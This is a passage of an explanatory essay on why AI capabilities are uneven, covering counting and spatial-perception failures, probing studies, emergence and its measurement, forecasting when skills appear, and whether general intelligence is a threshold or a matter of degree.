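Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration fits this view. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked which kind best predicted results up to six months ahead. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. All three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. But the study has no measure of such work, and reasoning models differ from earlier ones not only in their reinforcement learning but also in using more computing per answer. The poor evaluation designs that METR got from models also fit this view.

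The fourth measure, WeirdML, doesn't fit the view well. Progress on it didn't accelerate, although its automatic scoring makes it about as checkable as the other three.

Counting objects in pictures is even harder to reconcile with Karpathy's view. A program can draw a million pictures with known numbers of mugs, a model can try each one any number of times, and grading takes a single comparison. By Karpathy's three conditions, counting should have been one of the first skills models mastered. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach illustrates the view with models that give bad advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. But that question also has a right answer that a program could check, which is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed.

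A checkable reward probably makes fast progress possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a developer still has to do the training. Epoch AI suggests this applies to WeirdML, which has an unusual set-up. But anyone can say afterwards that a weak skill wasn't trained, so the explanation predicts much less unless developers disclose what they train on.

### Letters and pictures

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. "Strawberry" may arrive as two or three numbers, and the model can count the r's only if it has learned how each piece is spelled. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, a 2025 paper, found that models get the first letter directly from a token's initial representation but assemble the later letters gradually in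 higher layers.

*CharBench* (2025) found that letter-counting errors depend more on how often the letter occurs than on how the word is split into tokens, so keeping count seems to be a separate difficulty. Some small models hardly count at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered with one fixed number, typically 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

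Training data can affect performance even when the rules and rewards stay the same. *Skill Issue* (2026) had three small models play games such as Nim and tic-tac-toe in several languages. On average, they played best in English, and their results in Hebrew were consistently among the weakest.

Pictures go through a similar conversion. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. Developers usually train the encoder to match pictures with their captions. Captions rarely give a count, so according to *CountVideoBench* (2026) the encoder gets "essentially no supervision for cardinality", or the number of things shown. *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name* (2026) suggests that this training may also weaken the encoder's record of which patches resemble each other. A connecting part then passes the patches' lists of numbers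 to a language model in one long row, which hides which patches lie below others.

*Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested both suspicions on LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The study compared four encoders, each with and without two-dimensional position markers, and kept the language model and training recipe the same.

| Encoder | Counting accuracy | With two-dimensional positions |
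|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.8% | 29.0% |
| SigLIP | 58.1% | 48.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 53.2% | 40.2% |
| AIMv2 | 73.9% | 71.9% |

Changing the encoder moved the score by up to 27 points. The best encoder, AIMv2, was trained with a generative objective, not just to match pictures with captions. The position markers helped on some other tests but made counting worse with every encoder. None of the versions reached the 89.1% of Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, so neither change comes close to explaining the problem fully. The pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, and Alam and colleagues didn't test how much that mattered.

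### When the information doesn't reach the answer

Several studies from 2026 found that much of the information survives the encoder, which counts against the simple explanation that the encoder loses the count. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models copy a grid of coloured squares as a table of numbers. With three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of 6 × 6 grids perfectly and none of the 9 × 9 grids. Its accuracy on single squares fell from 99.9% to 65.6%, so a constant error rate compounding as *pⁿ* doesn't explain the whole drop.

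On 12 × 12 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% of squares right, barely better than guessing. The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from a model's internal numbers. Using the numbers from the same model's encoder, the probe got every square of a 32 × 32 grid right.

The encoder did lose detail on denser grids, and the loss depended on where the squares' edges fell relative to the patches. Two pictures that look equally hard to a person can therefore differ in difficulty for a model. This may partly explain why models in the mug exam often failed one picture in a family every time and solved the other three.

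In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones on a Go board. It counted up to 49 stones perfectly but never counted 50 or more correctly, often answering 49, 5 or 6. Yet it could judge with over 70% accuracy whether a board of 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters. The quantity was therefore available in some form, but the model had no link from that quantity in a picture to the number word. The study also used a probe to test the model's encoder, but this is weaker evidence because the probe marks each stone and the researchers add up the marks. It shows that the encoder preserves where the stones are, not that it has a total. The much larger Qwen3-VL-32B did well up to about five stones but was close to guessing beyond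 eight.

The most thorough of these studies is by Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*. Each picture has a set of red points and a set of blue points that differ by a shift, rotation or change of scale, and a typical question is which way the red points should move to line up with the blue. The pictures contain no recognisable objects, so a model can't guess from what it knows about things like cups and tables. Open models that got 85% to 94% on older spatial tests scored between 47% and 52%, about what guessing gives. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions.

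Yet a probe on the last layer of these models could tell left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy. When a model answered wrongly, the right word was typically its second choice. When LLaVA-NeXT got the coordinates as text instead of a picture, its accuracy at judging whether the two sets were aligned rose from 47% to 89% on the simplest layout. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, rose from 76% to 100% on the same questions.

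Leading models scored 77% to 83% overall, much better than the open models, while untrained people scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question. But the gain from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4 was modest, from 74.8% to 81.4%, even though a program can check the answers to these spatial questions. Over the same period, OpenAI's models became able to settle open problems in mathematics. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) cites research in which post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, improved reasoning more than perception. That finding would also fit the mug exam, where 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

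### Abilities that leave few traces in text

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that capability is uneven because models learn mostly from the written results of human thinking, which omit much of the thinking itself. A published proof, for example, leaves out the moment when its author noticed that an earlier approach was hopeless. Models should therefore be weak at abilities that rarely show in text, such as monitoring their own work, changing strategy and learning on the job.

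Mineault and colleagues' main example is a web app for practising chess positions with a mate in one move. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build it, ten times each. The models wrote competent code for boards with draggable pieces, but none could reliably complete the task, and the most common fault was an invalid chess position. Claude Code, an agent that could run programs and got feedback, kept repeating a failing approach even though it had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues say that newer models may well get this right. The example illustrates their idea that the models lack self-monitoring, but the failures could also have another cause, such as a poor grasp of chess.

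They also surveyed the 37 benchmarks that developers reported when launching those Claude and Gemini models and GPT-5.2. Nearly all tested abilities such as planning and logical reasoning. Only two tested what their scheme calls rarely explored abilities, so developers had few chances to notice how the models did on these. The two were ARC-AGI-2, which requires adapting to new rules, and a customer-service test, which requires reading other people's intentions.

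The scheme lists visual perception among the abilities that AI has mastered, but most of the errors on the mug exam were in visual perception. And AI systems beat ARC-AGI-2 quickly once people worked on it.

Their third piece of evidence is the ratio of a model's 80% time horizon to its 50% time horizon. This ratio has stayed near 0.2 since GPT-4, while the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people the ratio is about 0.04, which Mineault and colleagues attribute partly to people's ability to notice and repair mistakes. Whether the lower ratio is better depends on which horizon you hold fixed. If a person and a model both have an 80% horizon of one hour, the person's 50% horizon is 25 hours and the model's is 5 hours, so the person looks far more robust. If both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the person's 80% horizon is 29 minutes and the model's is 2.4 hours, so the model looks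 better. Pooling workers of differing skill may again explain part of the difference.

Some evidence suggests that models err more because they fail to use information they have than because they lack it. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's internal numbers, whether it was about to miscount. The probes were nearly perfect on two of the four small models and less accurate on the other two. Asking a model again only when the probe predicted an error raised counting accuracy by up to 15.6 points, with no further training.

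Memory gives a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games once the software around it kept its earlier reasoning, so adding a missing ability doesn't always require new training data. Mineault and colleagues propose collecting recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud, starting with around 500 hours. Nobody yet knows whether training on such data would make models less uneven.

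### A toy task with a hidden first step

In a large model, researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires, so they can't tell which one the model got wrong. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built a task in which all the intermediate results are known. A board has five slots, and four records each add a weight to one slot. The network reads a series of boards and predicts what kind of board comes next.

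Only slot 1 matters. The board is low if the weights in slot 1 total 12 units or less, high if they total 24 or more, and neutral if they fall in between. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone.

| Switch | Next board low | Next board neutral | Next board high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To predict well, the network has to infer enough about slot 1 to classify the board, then carry the state of the switch forward. Tsiokos trained it only on the final prediction and never gave it the totals.

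Before training, a probe could read the slot 1 total correctly 26% to 37% of the time. After training, it could do so 97% to 98% of the time. Its accuracy on the totals of the other four slots, which the prediction doesn't depend on, fell from about 30% to between 5% and 10%. So the network learned the part of the first step that the second step uses.

Its average error was tiny, but on some series of boards its probabilities were off by 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The two rows of the table are exactly that far apart, so the prediction was as bad as if the switch had been in the wrong position.

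In a later version, Tsiokos tested all 24,435 possible combinations of totals. Networks from three training runs got 58, 328 and 87 of them wrong. Of these 473 errors, 433 had a slot 1 total at or next to a cutoff, although fewer than 4% of all combinations do. The network probably has only an approximate total, which is enough to tell 5 from 20 but not reliably 12 from 13, which belong to different categories. A slightly imprecise total therefore makes no difference on most boards but makes the answer completely wrong on a few. Extra training on boards at the cutoffs didn't reliably fix this.

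The format of the information mattered too. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, the three runs got 0, 0 and 2 combinations wrong. When he supplied the same totals as plain numbers, they got 317, 121 and 10 wrong. The training data was identical in both cases, so the difference doesn't fit Gans's explanation of local failures as gaps in what a model has covered.

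These networks have about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos ran each version three times on one family of tasks. He doesn't claim that large models work this way. The hidden step also doesn't explain all the errors. In one check, 42 series had large errors, and 19 of those had no identified cause. Gazak and colleagues did find the same gap between information that a probe can read and information that affects the answer in models about 200,000 times the size. Researchers could test whether errors in large models also cluster near category boundaries, for instance on pictures in which a mug is half hidden.

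### Removing a weakness or moving it

Extra training should remove a weakness that comes only from lack of practice, but it may damage other skills if they compete for the same parts of the model. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) develops a theory of such competition, in which training has a limited amount of change to distribute and different goals can interfere with each other. Gazak and colleagues' training experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B give some evidence. Each row of the table is for 1,000 examples.

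| Extra training | Effect on the trained skill | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of point question | Large gain | Up 4.4 points on an older spatial test |
| Rotation only | None, still at chance (51%) | Shift questions fell from 47% to 30.5% |
| Questions on a square grid only | Not the question here | Direction questions on a circular grid fell from 51% to 26% |

Mixed training removed much of the weakness, but narrow training could shift it to another task. After practising only on the square grid, the model used words such as "left" on the circular grid, where they were never the right answer. Training on the circular grid raised accuracy on the square grid by 22 to 50 points in the models tested. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* as saying that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people". The circular-grid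 result is an exception, and it shows that the choice of training examples can matter a great deal.

The successful training hardly changed the encoders. Nearly all the gain came from the earlier and middle layers of the language model, which learned to arrange existing information so the last layers could use it. This may be why rotation didn't improve. Probes could read rotation from the encoders only 57% to 78% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for shifts and scale, so there was less information to arrange.

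Damage from narrow training can also be avoided. In the toy study, Tsiokos took a network that computed the totals exactly for all 1,555 possible series of weights in one slot and trained it on the prediction alone. After a single update, it got only 393, 5 and 518 of them right in the three runs. When he kept training the totals alongside the prediction, the network got at least 24,419 of the 24,435 combinations right at the end. Large developers train on many skills together, which is closer to the second case.

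The evidence is mixed on whether the capability profiles of leading models are becoming smoother. The jaggedness index fell between two Gemini models, and winning scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose steeply within a year. On the point pictures, however, OpenAI's models gained less than seven points in two years. A popular benchmark gives developers something to train on, so the weaknesses that people measure most probably disappear fastest. A fair test would give several generations of models the same broad set of tasks, including some that no developer has trained on.

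## Whether skills appear suddenly or gradually

Extra training can turn a weak skill into a strong one, as it did with the point pictures. To find out whether such a skill develops gradually or suddenly, researchers can compare finished models of increasing size or follow one model through its training. In both cases they are looking for emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of a skill.

### Abilities that small models lack

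*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One example is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored well above chance. That version took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

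The model size at which an ability appears depends on the method as well as the ability, as Wei and colleagues point out. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers, but writing out the steps helped specially trained models with only 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers.

A long stretch without improvement is also poor evidence of a permanent limit. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and its makers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. PaLM, a later model with much the same design and 540 billion parameters, did better than chance.

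### The same answers with partial credit

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model answers 12,361 to the sum 4,512 + 7,839 = 12,351, it has four of the five digits right, but all-or-nothing scoring gives it the same zero as a model that answers 7. The whole answer is right only if every digit is, so the chances of getting each digit right multiply, as in the hundred-step job.

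Their argument starts from the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. If each digit is one token and errors are independent, an answer with *L* digits gives

$$\text{accuracy}=e^{-L\times\text{loss}},\qquad \text{wrong digits}=L\,(1-e^{-\text{loss}}).$$

The table applies this to five-digit answers from an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

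| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per digit | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One digit right | 20% | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| All five digits right | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

On a test with 100 sums, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next smallest about two. A chart of the models' accuracy would stay near zero and then climb, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start.

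Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was steady. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than chance would give, so some of the zeros in earlier charts came from tests that were too short.

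Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump without any compounding. Suppose a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%. The model's accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1, but its Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used Brier scores instead of accuracy.

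They also report that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because the figure would be high anyway if most of the tests used those two scoring methods.

### Jumps that partial credit doesn't remove

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, answers that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei sees little point in giving 37 partial credit for being close. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct. Jump height is better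 for tracking her progress, while the chance of clearing the hurdle is better for predicting whether she will get over it.

Partial credit also requires knowing what the parts of a task are. For a sum, they are the digits, but for a long piece of reasoning, as the same post points out, nobody may know how to divide the task into simpler, predictable pieces until a model can already do it.

Some jumps also appear on smoother measures. When models transliterated words from the phonetic alphabet, the loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, and on another task several scores with partial credit all rose sharply at the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported abilities are mirages, and they don't deny that jumps like these can happen.

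The two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. In 2022 Wei and colleagues had already found six tasks on which small models' loss improved with size while their scores stayed near chance, but this didn't tell them at what size the scores would start to rise. If a smooth measure such as loss can't predict that size, it can help explain a jump afterwards, but the jump is still a surprise.

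### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Loss could also fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that models learn in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a small procedure. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also suppose that the *k*-th quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, the remaining loss after *n* quanta is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, which is a smooth curve.

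They built a dataset with this structure, in which each example names one of 500 subtasks and contains 100 random bits. The task is to say whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that subtask is odd or even. With *α* at 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05%, so suddenly mastering the hundredth hardly changes a network's average loss. In training, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each one, while the average loss fell smoothly.

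This proves that a smooth average can hide hundreds of abrupt changes, but not that language models learn this way. Michaud and colleagues also examined about 10 million tokens of text with Pythia, a family of open models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that the gradual cases rely on many quanta, each of which helps a little. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since one quantum can explain any sudden drop and many quanta can explain any gradual one.

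The model's numerical predictions are easier to test, and the results are mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts how fast loss falls with more parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. In a related theory from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, instead of finishing one before starting the next.

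### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Most charts of emergence show one training run at each model size. But training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data and settings can end differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 runs at each size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of runs that mostly failed.

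As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. Suppose that a successful run scores 95% and a failed one 2%. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 39% to 58%, while the most common score jumps from 2% to 95%. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump, and will see it at a different size if they repeat the experiment. In a counting task with 250 runs per size, Zhao and colleagues found one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

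There was also a real threshold, but it came before the typical run's performance jumped. No single-layer model learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, when most runs still failed.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce them. They found the same thing in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question.

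| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters had no failed runs at 10%. Runs that scored near 0% hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, in which guessing gives 25%. The experiment therefore shows a model suddenly learning how to answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model acquires knowledge suddenly.

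In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten complete training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, instead of taking the shortcut of replacing layers. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied between runs. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

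The researchers also identified what had changed. A transformer has many attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point in the text. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy had mainly lacked the ability to draw on the right tokens. However, they tested one item at a time, and the moment of success varied slightly between items, so a score averaged over many items would rise a little more gradually.

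### Predicting the score of a larger model

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can predict its loss fairly well, but Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of 46 tasks. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped, was too noisy or had no trend. The results also depended on details of the set-up. Performance on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, although both studies trained models on the same collection of web text.

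Forecasts are more accurate over smaller increases in compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained 130 models and fitted a rule in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of training compute. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves that logarithm, accuracy rises from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50% and then 71%. For models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for the fit, the rule's average error was 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks and 5.6 points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

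But they left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy. Their rule can therefore predict how a skill will improve once it is visible, which is easier than predicting when it will appear. Forecasting is also harder across a large gap in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) obtained useful forecasts for a Pythia model only from models with at least about a hundredth of its compute.

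*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to get information about models that always fail. A model sees either the beginning of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K without hints, models in the paper's main series scored almost nothing until they reached 10²² operations of training compute. With half of the words of the solution visible, models with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. Accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of compute, so the researchers fit one curve to both and use it to predict how a large model would score without help.

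Their best result used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model with access to the solution influences each choice of token. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points. The larger model scored 25.9%, and a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

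This largely answers Wei's objection that smooth measures don't predict jumps. But the method works only where somebody has a correct solution or a stronger model, so it can't be used on open problems. The main tests also leave out families in which every model scored zero without help. Those families would have shown how often the method predicts a skill that doesn't appear, and a developer can't know in advance which ones they are.

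Randomness between runs also limits forecasts. If half of the runs at some size score 95% and the other half score 2%, a perfect forecast of the average is 48.5%, which is wrong by 46.5 points for every run. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the chance of success separately from the score of a successful run.

In Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiments, training loss formed a single smooth cluster across 80 runs, while loss on the skill itself formed several. This complicates the popular shortcut of assuming that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same capabilities, even when nobody can say in advance what those are. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence for this assumption in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Equal training loss may be a good guide to most skills but fail for one that is just becoming learnable.

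### Predicting the moment during training

A developer with only one large run can instead watch that run for early signs of a skill. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with tiny two-layer models and a skill called induction, which means continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The early sign was an attention head learning to look at the previous token, which usually happens before a model can do induction. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in random seed. They acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the early sign, or about 15% of the run.

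A forecast interval about 300 steps wide, set using half of the runs, contained the moment the skill appeared in all 15 of the other runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast was right for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 of 10 runs in a new artificial language. A drop in training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

The rule was less reliable than these results suggest. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, more than doubled the delay. Howe then found that the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the early sign appeared, and this proportional rule held in all five runs of a further test. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the early sign also appeared in all ten models that he had prevented from learning induction. He avoided these false alarms by waiting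 for a second sign, a slight improvement in the behaviour itself.

Howe could choose these signs because researchers already knew how small transformers perform induction. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large model learns to prove theorems, so a developer wouldn't yet know which early sign to look for.

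## Whether general intelligence is a threshold or a matter of degree

A developer who could forecast when AI will gain each skill would still have to decide whether a given set of skills amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the range of thinking people do. Some researchers believe a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, while others measure it in levels or percentages.

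### Deutsch's argument for a threshold

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case for a threshold in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object as closely as you like.
2. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do what it does.
3. What sets people apart is that they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
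4. This ability is universal. A system that has it can, given enough time and memory, reach any explanation that any other system can reach.
5. So a system either is a universal explainer or isn't, and universal explainers differ only in speed, memory and what they have learned so far.

The model for the threshold view is the computer. A machine with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result isn't positive, can compute anything a supercomputer can. A non-programmable pocket calculator can't, even if it has 500 built-in functions. Deutsch calls the step from limited machines like the calculator to fully programmable ones a jump to universality.

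The first two premises show only that AGI is possible, so the argument for a threshold depends on the fourth. Mathematicians have precisely defined a program and proved that one computer can imitate all the others. Nobody has defined an explanation as precisely, so the fourth premise has no comparable proof. Deutsch defends it mainly by arguing that all thinking is computation, which a person could carry out with enough time and paper. But a person might follow the steps of a mind that understands something without understanding it themselves. The argument also supports only part of the premise, because it implies that no mind could in principle be beyond ours, but not that a system able to explain some things must be able to explain everything.

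The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture invented a new kind of code, which looks like creating an explanation, at least in mathematics. Deutsch would have to say either that the model is a universal explainer or that it didn't create the explanation. He doesn't think output alone can settle this, because the answer depends on whether the knowledge originated in the program or came from the people who made it. His threshold could therefore exist even if no benchmark could detect it.

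### From universality to success rates

Universality concerns what is possible with unlimited time, while a success rate always belongs to some limit on time. Suppose a system that works on a problem for *T* hours solves it with probability

$$P=1-2^{-T/\tau},$$

where *τ* is the time it needs for an even chance. For a universal explainer, *τ* is finite for every problem that has a solution. For other systems, it is infinite for some of them. With ten hours per attempt, a *τ* of 5 hours gives a success rate of 75%, and a *τ* of 10,000 hours gives 0.07%. A tester who made 100 attempts at the second problem would have a 7% chance of seeing even one success. Two systems on opposite sides of Deutsch's line would probably both score zero.

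Universal computers are very uneven in capability. A home computer from 1982 is universal, but with the programs of its day it would lose to any chess grandmaster. A language model that can write unlimited steps is also universal in this sense, but it can still miscount mugs. Deutsch can accept this, since he thinks these systems lack the right program, but it means that a sharp threshold in his sense is compatible with any capability profile.

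Error correction is the part of the computer analogy that transfers best. Deutsch points out that long computations need it because small errors otherwise accumulate. Voting on each step, which corrected the models' errors on Tower of Hanoi but not on the hardest checker moves, has a threshold. If a system makes independent errors on less than half of its attempts at every step, enough voting makes a job of any length feasible. However, the threshold applies separately to each kind of step, so a system can meet it for some kinds and not others.

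ARC Prize's *Results* contains the closest thing to a jump in the capability of whole systems. The table shows every model dated between 7 October and 20 November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 (the coloured grids) and ARC-AGI-3 (the games without instructions).

| Model | Grids | Games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
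| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The models' scores are spread between 57% and 96% on the grids, but on the games every score is either above 97% or below 6%. ARC Prize noticed a similar "binary-like pattern" within the games. Once a leading model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels.

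The gap depends partly on the set-up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score fell as low as 17.5% when it reasoned less, but with its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so working out the rules is most of the task. A jump on one family of games doesn't necessarily mean a jump in general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

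### Levels and percentages

The graded view starts from performance on tasks and leaves aside how a system achieves it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" mean at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI as of September 2023, although these models were already Competent at writing short essays.

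A system's level can depend heavily on how many tasks count as "most." A hypothetical system might score at the 99th, 99th, 95th, 92nd, 90th, 90th, 60th, 30th, 10th and 5th percentiles on ten tasks. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means six of the ten tasks, but only Competent if it means seven and Emerging if it means eight.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme makes generality itself binary, because it classes every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered and how varied they are.

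*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the levels with a percentage. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
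|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
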